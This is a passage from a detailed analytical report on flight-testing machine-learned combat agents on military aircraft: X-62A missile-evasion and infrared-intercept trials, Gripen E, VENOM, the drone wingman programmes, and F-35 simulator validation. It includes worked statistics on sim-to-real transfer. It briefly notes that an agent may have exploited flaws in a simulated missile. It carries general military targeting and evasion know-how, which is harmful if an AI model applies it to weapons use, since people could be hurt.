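Lockheed Martin reports more than 100 test points, or roughly 17 per flight. If the team divided 100 of them equally among five agents, each agent got 20, spread over several scenarios.

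The aircraft received a simulated missile warning, so the flights did not test whether it would notice a real missile, although Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) reports that the onboard AI detected the missile. In combat, the warning might come late or be false. The Aviationist also points out that besides making hard turns, pilots evade missiles with chaff, flares and jamming. No published account mentions Have Remy's agents using any of those three.

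The agents therefore had to escape by manoeuvring. A hard turn forces the missile to turn too, but it also slows the aircraft, which may need that speed for the next turn. Autonomy Global reports that the agents pulled just under 6g, close to the aircraft's limit, without dropping below a minimum speed.

Wu said the agents mostly did what a pilot would expect, such as rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving. Sometimes they made moves he didn't recognise as missile evasion. Wang remembered an agent making a left turn. A pilot would bank left and pull back on the stick, but the agent banked right and pushed forward. This reversed the lift, so the aircraft swung left into a dive while the crew floated out of their seats.

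That manoeuvre does not necessarily mean the simulator was wrong. The agent may have done the same thing in training, where nobody was on board to feel it. Shield AI's agent, which closed on its target too fast for the pilots' liking, may also have behaved that way in training. An uncrewed aircraft could use such a turn freely if its structure allowed it. But the agent might also have found a weakness in the simulated missile's guidance. The flight test could not show whether it had, because the missile was simulated there too.

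### Did the agents fly as they had in simulation?

Wang, Wu and Beard said they judged the project by whether the agents behaved in the air as they had in simulation, not by how many missiles they dodged, since some scenarios were impossible to survive. All three concluded that the agents' behavior did carry over. Lockheed Martin calls the transfer from simulation to flight "robust", but neither the company nor the Air Force has published a figure to support this.

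The company says students gave feedback on "novel AI monitoring algorithms", which assess how well an agent reproduces its simulated performance in the real world. It does not explain what these algorithms calculate, how large a difference they allow or what results they produced.

The impossible scenarios are a good reason not to publish a success rate on its own. If a third of the scenarios could not be survived, a perfect agent would still be hit a third of the time. But the team could have repeated each test point in the simulator, with the same agent, starting position and missile, and counted how often the flight and the simulation ended the same way. Impossible scenarios would not lower that figure as they lower a success rate, although including many of them would make agreement easier to achieve.

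Researchers who work on small drones do publish such comparisons. *Crazyflow* (2026), which presents a drone simulator, pairs simulated flights with real ones and calculates the root-mean-square distance between the two positions:

gap = √( average over time of |p_real(t) − p_sim(t)|² ),

where p is the drone's position. Squaring the distances makes a few large errors count for more than many small ones. For one popular small drone, the gap was at least 46 per cent smaller than in other widely used simulators.

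This measure is harder to interpret for missile evasion, because small differences grow as they do in a dogfight, and a completely different manoeuvre may work just as well. Even two paths that stay within 50 feet of each other could have different outcomes, with the missile hitting on one and narrowly missing on the other.

Engineers can find the cause of a difference between flight and simulation by testing the agent and the flight model separately. First they replay the observations recorded in flight to the agent on the ground and check that it produces the same commands. If it doesn't, the fault is probably in the software or the computer, as with the graphics processors that changed the outcomes of Lockheed Martin's fights in AlphaDogfight. Then they feed the recorded commands into the simulator. If the simulated aircraft follows a different path, the flight model is wrong or the wind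 was different.

Comparing simulated and real results can be useful even with few real flights. In *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (2026), a drone using its camera flew through a moving gap in 99.3 per cent of 1,000 simulated attempts, but in only 8 of 10 real ones. If its true success rate had still been 99.3 per cent, it would fail two or more times in only about one in 500 sets of ten flights. The ten real flights were enough to show that performance had fallen, but not exactly how much.

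With five or more agents, Have Remy could also check whether those that did best in simulation did best in the air. Five agents can be ranked in 120 ways, so the simulated and flight rankings would be unlikely to match exactly by chance. For a programme that chooses its agents by simulated score, a correct ranking may matter more than accurate scores.

No one involved has described a specific mismatch between simulation and flight, but the team evidently found things to change. Lockheed Martin says its engineers recreated in simulation the behaviour they had seen in flight, then debugged the software and tested updates within hours. Autonomy Global reports that they updated the software almost overnight between batches of flights. Recreating the behaviour is evidence of a good simulator, but the evidence is weaker because the company hasn't said whether the simulator reproduced it straight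 away or only after the engineers had adjusted the simulator. Because of the updates, the 100 test points may cover several versions of each agent.

Even perfect agreement between the two settings would not validate the simulated missile, because both used it. If it turned too slowly, the results would still match.

### HAVE HEAT: following a real jet by its heat

HAVE HEAT replaced the simulated threat with a piloted T-38, a two-seat jet trainer, according to AIN's *U.S. Air Force Demonstrates AI-Controlled Fighter Intercepts* (2026). The X-62A carried a Legion Pod, an infrared search and track sensor that fighters already use. It follows other aircraft by their heat. As TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’* explains, the sensor emits nothing that could alert the target and is immune to radio-frequency jamming. It also helps against stealthy aircraft, whose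 shape and materials hide them mainly from radar.

The opponent in ACE's 2023 dogfights was also a real aircraft, but it reported its own position. According to TWZ, Hefron told reporters in 2024 that both aircraft carried pods that exchanged this information over a data link. He added that the data was noisier than in simulation. Valpiani said the team still found many differences from the simulator.

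It is not entirely clear how much the agent contributed to finding the T-38. An Air Force spokesman, Chase Kohler, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* that humans had locked onto the targets in the earlier dogfights, while the aircraft's AI did so this time. But Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes the X-62A tracking the T-38 with the pod and feeding the data to an agent, which flew the aircraft. Most likely, the pod's own software detected the T-38 and the agent decided how to fly. If so, the flights provide much evidence about whether an agent can work from real tracking data, but little about whether a learned system can find an aircraft in an infrared image.

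Lockheed Martin says it integrated the agents with the X-62A and tested them on the ground in three months. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, also gives three months for all the ground testing of HAVE HEAT and HAVE HOLIDAYS, a parallel project that tried out another company's agent and improved safety rules. This figure may not include designing and training the agents, so it is not directly comparable with the longer preparation that Search described for ACE.

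### Twenty-seven intercepts out of how many?

Lockheed Martin reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights. Air & Space Forces Magazine attributes the figure to the company, and Kohler's announcement for the Air Force does not include a number.

Neither organisation has published the number of attempts, so the agent's failure rate is unknown. It would be zero if the 27 intercepts came from 27 attempts, and about a third if they came from 40. The company's vice president Ron Fehlen said the AI could close the loop from sensor to action "effectively and reliably". The 27 intercepts give some support for "effectively", but "reliably" can't be assessed without the number of failures. Even 27 successes in a row would leave some doubt about the agent's long-run failure rate.

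An intercept also has no published definition beyond reaching "a tactical intercept position". This could mean settling a mile behind an aircraft that is flying straight and level, or reaching a point from which a missile would probably hit one that is turning hard. A clear standard might require the agent to get within a set distance, keep its nose within a few degrees of the target and hold that position for several seconds. Readers could judge the Dutch interceptor drone's results against its three-metre standard.

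Neither organisation has said whether the T-38 manoeuvred to escape or released flares, which can distract an infrared sensor. It may well have flown a planned route, since a first test of a new sensor would sensibly start with a predictable target.

Lockheed Martin's stated objective, which was more modest than Fehlen's claim, was to show that the X-62A and its software could use real sensor data to guide an agent's behaviour. Twenty-seven intercepts over eight flights are good evidence that they could, because each one required the pod, the agent and the flight controls to work together.

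### What was real and what was simulated

| Element | Have Remy, autumn 2025 | HAVE HEAT, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Real X-62A with a crew | Real X-62A with a safety pilot |
| Opponent | Simulated surface-to-air missile | Real T-38 with a pilot |
| Sensor data on the opponent | Simulated | Real infrared tracking from the Legion Pod |
| Weapon | The attacking missile, simulated | None reported |
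| Electronic attack | None reported | None reported |
| Decision to fire | Not part of the task | None reported |

Unlike Have Remy, HAVE HEAT used a real opponent and real sensor data, but the fight was easier in some respects. A missile is guided to hit the aircraft, whereas the T-38 may have done nothing to resist. Have Remy was also more simulated than ACE's dogfights two years earlier, which had a real opponent. Have Remy mainly added a method of training and selecting agents quickly.

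Neither project included a situation in which the agent should have held fire. An infrared track shows where a hot object is but does not by itself establish whose it is, and the X-62A's crew already knew that the T-38 was the target. The Air Force still expects a human to authorise lethal attacks, so a later trial would have to include that authorisation between the intercept and the shot.

### What a real sensor tests

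A data link gives an agent its opponent's position whichever way it turns, but an agent that relies on a sensor can lose the opponent through its own flying. The aircraft's body blocks part of the pod's view, so a turn that improves the X-62A's position might also hide the T-38. The agent has to choose manoeuvres that keep the target in view or predict where it will reappear. None of the earlier X-62A flights could test this. The drone that flew through moving gaps had the same difficulty, because its camera lost sight of the gap just before the crossing. Outside the training simulator, its performance also dropped more than that of a version that always received full information.

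An infrared sensor normally measures direction much better than distance. The interceptor drone estimated distance from its target's apparent size, but a jet several miles away may be only a point of heat. An aircraft can instead fly sideways and measure how far the direction to the target changes:

distance ≈ sideways movement / change in direction,

with the change in radians. Suppose the aircraft moves half a mile sideways and the direction changes by 0.05 radians, or about three degrees. The target is then 10 miles away, provided it has stayed still. If the target has moved a tenth of a mile in the same direction, the change is only 0.04 radians and the formula gives 12.5 miles.

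Tracking software can allow for steady movement, but it has much more trouble with a target that turns unpredictably. The intercept was therefore a much harder test of the distance estimate and the agent's flying if the T-38 manoeuvred than if it held a steady course. Lockheed Martin has not said how the agent obtained the distance, and the pod's data is classified.

Real sensor data also arrives late. A jet crossing at 400 knots moves about 340 feet in half a second. This shifts its bearing by only a third of a degree when seen from 10 miles away, but by more than six degrees from 3,000 feet. An intercept that begins at long range is therefore a relatively easy first test. A dogfight would be much harder, and the pod alone would not be enough because the agent would need to see in every direction.

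A real sensor also makes failures harder to explain, because either the pod or the agent might be at fault. Van Hamersveld and colleagues used a virtual target, and the X-62A's team could do the same by repeating a failed intercept against a simulated T-38 on the same path. If the agent succeeded, the pod or its data would be the most likely cause of the original failure.

The next sensor should help with distance but will introduce errors of its own. The Air Force is fitting the X-62A with a PhantomStrike radar, made by RTX, and Kohler expects the installation, ground tests and a few limited flights by the end of 2026. More elaborate tests should follow in early 2027. A radar finds distance by timing the echo of each pulse, but Search warns that the answer can be ambiguous, depending on how often it sends pulses. The greatest distance it can measure without confusion is

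c / (2f),

where c is the speed of light and f is the number of pulses a second. At 10,000 pulses a second this is 15 kilometres. The echo from an aircraft 20 kilometres away returns after the radar has sent its next pulse, so the aircraft can appear to be only 5 kilometres away. Radars reduce the problem by changing the pulse rate and comparing the answers.

The Air Force may give agents a larger part in this process. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) quotes a 2024 request to industry for a radar that machine-learning software could control directly, including in ways no human operator could, and whose raw data it could process. Such an agent would affect what it sees as well as how it flies. To train it, developers would need a simulator that reproduces the radar's raw signals and errors, which is much harder than supplying an opponent's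 position.

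## Moving agents to the XQ-58A, Gripen E and standard F-16

The X-62A is a one-off test aircraft, so an agent that has flown well on it still has to move to another aircraft before an air force can use it. X-62A flights show that a training method can produce agents that cope with real air and delays, but they show much less about how an agent will handle a different aircraft. Since 2023, developers have flown learned agents on the XQ-58A drone, the Swedish Gripen E fighter and a standard F-16.

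### The XQ-58A: three hours with nobody on board

On 25 July 2023, a machine-learned agent flew the XQ-58A Valkyrie, a jet-powered drone, for three hours over the Eglin range in Florida. According to an Air Force Research Laboratory photo caption, the flight followed millions of hours in the military battle simulator AFSIM, then 10 sorties on the X-62A, hardware-in-the-loop tests with the XQ-58A, and ground tests.

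The policy that flew the drone had probably not flown the X-62A. Terry Wilson, the programme's manager at the Air Force Research Laboratory, credited computing, simulation and hardware-in-the-loop tests with training an agent to fly the XQ-58 safely. The drone has far less thrust than an F-16, so a policy trained to fly the F-16 would command manoeuvres the drone cannot make. The X-62A sorties could still show that the team's code ran properly in flight and that its agents behaved sensibly with noisy measurements. The hardware-in-the-loop tests could then show that commands reached the drone's computers on time. But until the agent took control of the drone over Eglin, it had experienced how the drone responds in the air only in simulation.

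The drone had no safety pilot on board and relied on the laboratory's multi-layer safety framework, whose layers have not been disclosed. Without a pilot, some other safeguard had to detect problems, take control from the agent and bring the aircraft home. An onboard monitor can do this by switching to an ordinary autopilot when the aircraft nears a limit. An operator on the ground can also do it, but only over a radio link. Even a short delay matters near the ground, because an aircraft at 400 knots covers about 1,350 feet in two seconds. If the link fails, the drone needs a programmed response, such as flying to a set point and circling. A crewed F-15E flew in formation with the drone for at least part of the time. Its crew could have warned the operators of a problem they had missed, but no account suggests that the crew could take control of the drone.

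The test range also provided some of the protection that a safety pilot would. Nobody was on board and the ground below was clear of people, so the worst likely outcome was the loss of a drone. It was therefore reasonable to fly with less evidence than a crewed flight or a flight over a town would need.

Colonel Tucker Hamilton said the flight made it possible to develop agents with combat skills "immediately transferrable to other autonomy programs". The test methods and software interfaces may well transfer. It is harder to judge whether the skills will, because the laboratory says only that the agent solved a tactical "challenge problem" in flight, without describing the problem or how well the agent did.

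### Two agents on the Gripen E

Saab's Gripen E is a production fighter. Saab (2025) reports that Centaur, an agent made by the German company Helsing, controlled the aircraft on three flights, the first on 28 May 2025. The flights took place over the Baltic Sea, according to Helsing (2025), and a safety pilot could take back control at any time.

Helsing trained Centaur through self-play and claims that the agent gathers decades of virtual experience in as little as 24 hours. This is plausible because thirty years in a day is about 11,000 times real time, and about 105 copies of Sun and Tan's program could together reach that speed in one-against-one combat.

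Centaur's task was combat beyond visual range. By the third flight, on 3 June, its opponent was a real Gripen D with a human pilot, according to TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*. Centaur got its targeting data from the Gripen E's own sensors, about ten months before HAVE HEAT did something similar on the X-62A.

Centaur flew the manoeuvres and cued the pilot to fire, but the pilot decided whether to do so. No account mentions a missile launch, so the shots were presumably simulated. Leaving the firing decision to the pilot is a safeguard only if pilots reject bad cues.

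Neither company has said publicly who won. Helsing says Centaur already has "human-level capabilities" in complex missions, but one sortie against a crewed Gripen D could not establish that. A published score would also depend on how accurately the simulation modeled the missiles' flight.

Helsing and Saab took less than six months to get from the idea to the first flight, much less time than the preparation Search described for ACE. Both companies attribute this speed partly to the Gripen E's software, which accepts new programs quickly. A short preparation is not evidence that an agent is good.

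In 2026 Saab flew its own agent on the Gripen E, again in scenarios beyond visual range. Airforce Technology reports that the agent came from Saab's AI Fighter Pilot Academy, a set of simulation and evaluation tools that developers can reuse for other tasks and aircraft. The report does not include the number of flights, the identity of the opponent or who would have decided to fire. It is evidence that a second developer could train an agent in simulation and fly it on the same fighter, but it gives little indication of how well that agent fought.

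### VENOM: an F-16 from the ordinary fleet

The US Air Force has modified a handful of standard F-16s so that agents can fly them, under its VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model) programme. According to Air Force Materiel Command's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*, pilots first flew the modified jets in June 2026 to check that they still worked properly. In July a test pilot took off, handed control to an agent, and took it back to land.

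DARPA (2026) explains that the modification automates the flight controls and sensors "without changing the jet's core software". A pilot turns the agent on and off with a switch. Because the core software is unchanged, decades of F-16 flying are still evidence that the software moving the control surfaces is reliable, and the jet's built-in limits on hard manoeuvres presumably still apply. That record doesn't cover the new connection between the agent and the jet, which is why the June flights came first.

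The jets will serve DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme (AIR), which develops agents for groups of aircraft fighting beyond visual range. James Valpiani, who had moved from the Test Pilot School to manage AIR, told Aerospace America that VENOM agents will use the same sensors and communications as the rest of the fleet, whereas agents on the X-62A had "perfect" information and fought simulations. He said all earlier DARPA and Air Force research had used some kind of simulation in place of what a human pilot experiences.

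This fairly describes the X-62A's first flights, but the 2023 dogfights had a real opponent and HAVE HEAT also used a real sensor. VENOM will be new for the US Air Force mainly because agents will have to use all of a fighter's sensors at once. The missiles will still be simulated, as they are when human pilots train.

The agents will follow a human pilot's syllabus, starting with dogfighting and moving on to one-against-one fights at growing distances, then two against two and finally four against four. Valpiani said a new pilot needs perhaps one or two years to become proficient at four against four. At some point the agents will also face electronic warfare.

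The solicitation for DARPA's *AI Reinforcements (AIR)* programme described a four-year effort that would move from F-16s to an uncrewed combat aircraft. DARPA spent just over three years on the modification while its contractors trained agents in simulation. Unless DARPA extends the programme, there may be little time for the larger fights, which each need several aircraft in the air at once.

### Why long-range combat is harder to simulate

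A dogfight simulator mostly has to model flight accurately. In long-range combat, the outcome depends more on what each side can detect and how far its missiles reach, and both are harder to model than an airframe.

Many fighter radars distinguish aircraft from the ground by their closing speed, so an aircraft flying across the beam can disappear into the ground clutter. A pilot may turn that way to break a radar lock. An agent that always receives its opponent's exact position cannot learn to use or counter this manoeuvre.

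Missile models matter just as much. Sun and Tan simulated the same shot twice, from 16.2 nautical miles at an F-16 flying straight, and changed only the rule that steered the missile. With a simple guidance rule, the missile hit after 36 seconds at Mach 1.35. A more elaborate rule, which made the missile climb first, cut the time to 28 seconds and raised the speed to Mach 1.71. A target at 400 knots flies nearly a nautical mile in those eight seconds, so an agent that trained against the slower missile might turn away too late to escape the faster one. Sun and Tan treat the comparison as a rough check because the detailed records of the simulated shots no longer exist.

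Electronic attack is harder still, because each side hides how its jammers work and can reprogram them during a war. Sun and Tan admit that their simulator only partly covers jamming, communications, weather and countermeasures, and that its radar and missile models use simplified public figures.

The number of possible situations also grows quickly with the number of aircraft. A four-against-four fight has 16 pairs of opponents instead of one, and the four pilots on each side can choose their targets in 256 ways. Simulation also slows down as aircraft are added. Sun and Tan's program ran four against four at about a third of its one-against-one speed.

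No sensor measures an opponent's intention. An aircraft that turns away may be out of missiles, or it may be drawing its pursuer towards a second aircraft that has not yet turned on its radar. If every simulated opponent that turns away is retreating, the agent will learn that chasing is safe.

### How AIR models uncertainty

On its *AIR* programme page, DARPA asks for fast models that "capture uncertainty", including uncertainty about both sides and the effects of deception, and that improve automatically with more data. Such a model predicts a range of outcomes and the probability of each. For example, it might predict that a radar will detect a given aircraft 70 per cent of the time, where an ordinary simulator might use a fixed detection range.

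A detailed radar model may be far too slow for millions of episodes. Lockheed Martin is therefore building surrogate models of aircraft, sensors, electronic warfare and weapons, according to *Lockheed Lands $4.6M AI DARPA Contract*. To make a surrogate, engineers typically run a detailed model many times under different conditions and train a neural network to reproduce its results in a fraction of the time. BAE Systems is also using machine learning to model sensors, electronic warfare systems and weapons, according to Design & Development Today's *BAE Systems Lands $4M DARPA Contract for Tactical Autonomy Program*.

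DARPA has not published the contractors' methods. A standard way to capture uncertainty is to train several surrogates on different samples of the data. If surrogate i predicts the value μᵢ with a spread of σᵢ, then

total variance = average of σᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ.

Suppose three surrogates predict that a missile will arrive in 28, 30 and 32 seconds, each with a spread of one second. The average of σᵢ² is 1 and the variance of the predictions is about 2.7, so the total variance is about 3.7 and the overall spread is about 1.9 seconds. Data from more shots should bring the surrogates' predictions closer together and reduce the 2.7, but the 1 will remain because no two real missiles fly in exactly the same way.

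In training, the simulator can draw a different arrival time from this range in each episode, so the agent cannot rely on an exact time. This is domain randomisation with ranges based on data rather than an engineer's guess. Training for reward may also lead the agent to an unusual situation in which one surrogate is badly wrong. Disagreement between surrogates is a useful warning of this, and engineers can discount a tactic that works only where the surrogates disagree.

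Surrogates have a serious weakness. If the detailed model is wrong, they quickly reproduce its errors and may all agree on the wrong result. AIR therefore also aims to bring the government's existing models closer to real performance, according to UAS Vision's *Lockheed Martin to Develop Artificial Intelligence Tools for DARPA*. VENOM's flights can supply data on an F-16's own radar and data links, but very little on an enemy's latest jammer, which is the part of the model with the least data.

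Some of AIR's agents have already fought two against two in simulation. Li and Castor (2026), in *ML Prediction Models to Identify Novel Beyond Visual Range Tactics*, trained programs to predict the winner of these fights from 53 measurements, such as distance, height and remaining missiles. The best program was right 91.7 per cent of the time overall, and another was right 87.8 per cent of the time after one minute. Such a tool could help engineers find when an agent lost its advantage. But the high accuracy after one minute might also mean that the starting positions largely decided the result, or that one side won most of the fights, so always predicting that side would also be accurate.

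### An F-16 policy in four other aircraft

DARPA intends to move AIR's agents from F-16s to uncrewed aircraft. In an August 2026 paper, Sun and Tan used simulation to estimate how much performance an agent might lose in such a move. They trained one policy only on the F-16 and another on five aircraft types. Each policy then flew 960 one-against-one fights in every type against the same rule-based opponent. The table shows the percentage of fights won.

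| Aircraft | Trained on F-16 only | Same policy, F-16 controller throughout | Trained on all five types | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 52.8 | 53.1 | 65.9 | 31.9 |
| F-15 | 47.4 | 24.9 | 52.9 | 3.8 |
| F/A-18 | 22.0 | 1.9 | 33.5 | 11.4 |
| F-22 | 80.1 | 0.0 | 77.1 | 44.3 |
| F-4N | 32.5 | 26.0 | 47.1 | 8.8 |
| Average without the F-16 | 45.5 | 13.2 | 52.7 | 17.1 |

The F-16 policy averaged 45.5 per cent in the four unfamiliar aircraft, well above the 17.1 per cent for hand-written rules and about seven points below the policy that had trained on those aircraft. Its results varied widely between aircraft. The policy lost most of its fights in the F/A-18 but did better in the F-22 than in the F-16 it had trained on, probably because the F-22 is a better aircraft.

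The column for the F-16 controller shows that adapting the flight controller made the transfer possible. The policy leaves the control surfaces to this separate controller. With a controller adapted to the F-22, the policy won 80 per cent of its fights, but with the F-16's controller it won none, although its tactics were the same. Engineers who move an agent of this kind therefore need to rebuild and test the flight controller for each aircraft.

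The result does not apply to agents that move the stick and throttle themselves, as ACE's did, because they have no such layer. It also comes entirely from simulation, so it does not measure the simulation-to-reality gap. Sun and Tan had only the totals from an old experiment, with no separate training runs to compare, and they do not claim that the policy would suit every aircraft. All five types are crewed fighters, so moving to a slower drone might be a bigger change than any in the table.

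### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force divides the software of its new combat drones in a similar way. These Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are meant to fly alongside crewed fighters and take orders from their pilots. *Flight autonomy* software, which includes the autopilot, handles the basics of flying. *Mission autonomy* software, often called the AI pilot, turns a human's broad orders into specific manoeuvres.

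Anduril's YFQ-44A switched in flight between two mission programs, Shield AI's Hivemind and Anduril's own Lattice, according to Shephard Media's *Anduril marks new milestones with YFQ-44A flight tests*. General Atomics' YFQ-42A flew with a third, Collins Aerospace's Sidekick, for more than four hours while an operator on the ground sent it orders, Taylor reports in *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software*. Sidekick connected to the aircraft through a standard government interface, which should let the Air Force change the mission software without replacing the drone. These flights are good evidence that the connections work, but they did not test how well the software performs in combat.

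The companies have not disclosed how much of this software is learned. Shield AI used reinforcement learning for the agents it flew in ACE, but the version of Hivemind on the YFQ-44A may work differently. Ordinary route-planning code can carry out an order to patrol an area. *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports the first flight of another drone in October 2026, but an aircraft can also take off, follow a route and land autonomously without any learned software.

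The programme's one reported crash was on 6 April 2026, when a YFQ-42A came down shortly after take-off in the Californian desert, injuring no one. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) blames an error in the autopilot's calculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Flights resumed on 21 May with corrected software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) notes that the autopilot is separate from the mission software.

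In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), David Alexander says the company's standard autopilot had flown 9.3 million hours. But that autopilot flies drones that do not manoeuvre hard. The YFQ-42A needed a new one for fighter-like turns, and the new one had made only about 43 flights. The standard autopilot's record therefore provided almost no information about the fault.

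Alexander described the new autopilot as an inversion design. Such a controller starts from the motion it wants and uses a mathematical model of the aircraft to work out the control movements that will produce it, so an error in the model goes straight into the controls. Consider a hypothetical four-tonne aircraft in level flight, with wings producing about 39,000 newtons of lift. If the software places the centre of gravity five centimetres from where it really is, the unexpected turning force is

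39,000 × 0.05 ≈ 2,000 newton-metres,

about the same as hanging 100 kilograms two metres from the balance point. A simulator that contained the same wrong figure would show the aircraft flying perfectly. General Atomics has not said whether this happened.

Both drones have since fired missiles. In July 2026 a YFQ-44A launched an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert at a digital target. DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026) reports that the drone first carried inert missiles to test its handling, and that engineers then checked the data link between aircraft and weapon and rehearsed the operator's commands in simulation. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026) reports that Lattice found the target and computed the intercept, and that a person on the ground gave the order to fire. New Atlas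 calls the missile live, but Stassis's *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) cites an Air Force spokesperson who said it was inert, which normally means it carried no warhead.

In November a YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay, also at a digital target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). Carrying missiles inside keeps the drone's radar signature small (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*), but the missile then has to drop clear of the bay safely, and only a real launch can fully confirm that it does. Neither shot could test whether the drone would find a real aircraft or the missile would hit one. The Air Force says a human operator still decides whether to release a weapon, so these trials also did not test whether software could make that decision well.

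The Air Force ordered both drones into production in June 2026, before either had fired a missile. It wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and eventually 1,000, according to ExecutiveGov. DARPA plans to pass AIR's agents to the same programme after they fly on the F-16, so the Air Force may already have many of the drones by the time the agents are ready to fly them.

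## The F-35 simulator: what it took to make simulated trials count

Both combat drones fired their first missiles at digital targets, but simulated combat can count in an operational test only after officials accept the simulator. The F-35 fighter programme took nearly six years longer than planned to get that acceptance.

The F-35's simulator is the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE) at Naval Air Station Patuxent River in Maryland. Pilots sit in replica cockpits inside domed displays and fly against simulated aircraft, radars and missiles. Although the F-35 has a human pilot, its history is a guide to what a simulator needs for both human pilots and autonomous agents.

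### What the open-air ranges lacked

The F-35's job includes attacking targets behind modern air defences, where it would face many radars, missile batteries and fighters at once. American test ranges have few of the latest systems used by rival countries. They rely partly on radar signal emulators, which transmit like enemy radars and imitate their ability to track aircraft and guide missiles. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reported in 2019 that 16 of these emulators had made realistic tests possible. It added that neither the nine due to stay in Nevada nor the five going to a Californian range would be enough for some later tests.

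Secrecy is another obstacle because, as FlightGlobal notes, switching on the F-35's classified sensors in the open air could let foreign adversaries collect data on them. In Seapower's *F-35 Operational Evaluation May Resume in Mid-2020, Pentagon Tester Says*, the Pentagon's test director called the JSE "the only venue available other than actual combat against peer adversaries".

Most of the planned test missions were still real flights. DOT&E put the JSE's share at 64 missions, or 42 per cent of the total, which leaves about 88 for the open-air ranges. Pilots defended against enemy aircraft in 11 of the JSE missions and against cruise missiles in 22. The other 31 combined attacks on aircraft, ground targets and air defences.

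### Nearly six years late

The JSE was due at the end of 2017. In 2019 DOT&E expected it to be ready the following summer, and a year later it expected the trials in mid-to-late 2021. The pilots flew them in September 2023, finishing on the 21st, according to Military Times' *F-35 program finishes years-late tests needed for full production* (2023).

Part of the difficulty was the model of the F-35, F-35 In-A-Box, which runs the aircraft's actual software on commercial computers. This should reproduce the software's behaviour more faithfully than an imitation would, but it also makes the simulator depend on the manufacturer's code. Aviation Week's *U.S. Military Training Nears Leap In Simulation Capability* reports that disputes over intellectual property and licences added to the delay. According to Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the programme office found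 in August 2020 that the simulator did not fully represent the F-35 and could not support further testing until engineers fixed it. DOT&E also described persistent problems with how several models interacted, which were harder to solve while the pandemic kept the teams apart.

The Pentagon could not approve full-rate production, the highest planned pace of manufacture, until the trials were over. It had planned to decide in December 2019, but that October it postponed the decision by up to 13 months because of the JSE (Host, 2019). It gave approval in March 2024. GAO calculated in 2022 that the decision was already more than ten years later than originally planned, and blamed the simulator for much of the delay. The JSE can explain only the later years of the delay, since it was not due until the end of 2017.

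Meanwhile the Pentagon kept buying F-35s, and GAO reported plans for up to 152 a year. By the end of September 2023, the US services' share of production had reached 628 aircraft. The trials could still reveal faults for engineers to fix, but they came too late to affect the decision to buy those aircraft.

### Validation step by step

Engineers first verify a simulator by checking that the program does what its designers specified. They then validate it by comparing it with reality, and an official decides whether to accredit it for a particular use, such as testing whether an aircraft can evade a certain air-defence radar.

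1. The testers choose the quantity that matters most, which is the distance at which the radar first detects the aircraft. They decide to accept an average error of up to 2 nautical miles. At 480 knots the aircraft covers that distance in 15 seconds, which they judge too short to change whether the missile battery gets a shot. They set the limit before collecting any data, so that they cannot pick one the simulator happens to meet.

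2. The aircraft flies past the real radar eight times. The testers repeat each run in the simulator with the same route, height, aircraft software and radar settings. They subtract the live distance from the simulated one and get differences of 1, 2, 0, 2, 1, 1, 2 and 1 miles.

3. The average difference is 1.25 miles and the standard deviation, which measures the spread, is 0.71. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the simulator's average error is

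   1.25 ± 2.36 × 0.71 / √8, or about 0.7 to 1.8 miles,

   where 2.36 is the standard multiplier for eight runs. The simulated radar almost certainly detects the aircraft too early, but the whole interval is within the 2-mile limit, so the simulator passes.

4. The testers fly two more runs with a jammer switched on, and the differences are −4 and −6 miles. Averaged over all ten runs, the difference is exactly zero. This looks like perfect agreement, yet the simulator was wrong by an average of 5 miles in the runs with jamming. The testers therefore report the two conditions separately.

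5. The responsible official accredits the simulator for predicting when this radar will detect this aircraft, with the software and heights tested and no jamming. The accreditation does not cover whether a missile would then hit, because nobody compared that.

A statistical test that finds no significant difference is not enough reason to accept the simulator, since flying less makes that test easier to pass. With only the first three runs, the interval would stretch from −1.5 to 3.5 miles. It includes zero, so a standard test would find no significant difference, but the simulator could still be wrong by far more than the limit.

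Checking one quantity at a time is not enough to validate a simulation of a whole battle. A radar model and a missile model may each match their own live data but exchange information too quickly, so the simulated missile launches early.

### Accredited with 65 known deficiencies

The JSE team also worked from individual components to the whole system. DOT&E reported that by October 2022 the accrediting authority considered 74 per cent of the evidence packages on individual components likely to pass. By then the team was concentrating on whether the models interacted correctly, and had two faults left to fix before the trials.

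A committee overseeing the F-35 programme accredited the JSE "with limitations" on 1 September 2023. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* says the simulator still had 65 deficiencies, involving the model of the F-35, the simulated battlefield, and other friendly and enemy systems. DOT&E examined the workarounds, judged that the trials would be adequate, and let the trials begin. The pilots completed all 64 trials within three weeks of the accreditation.

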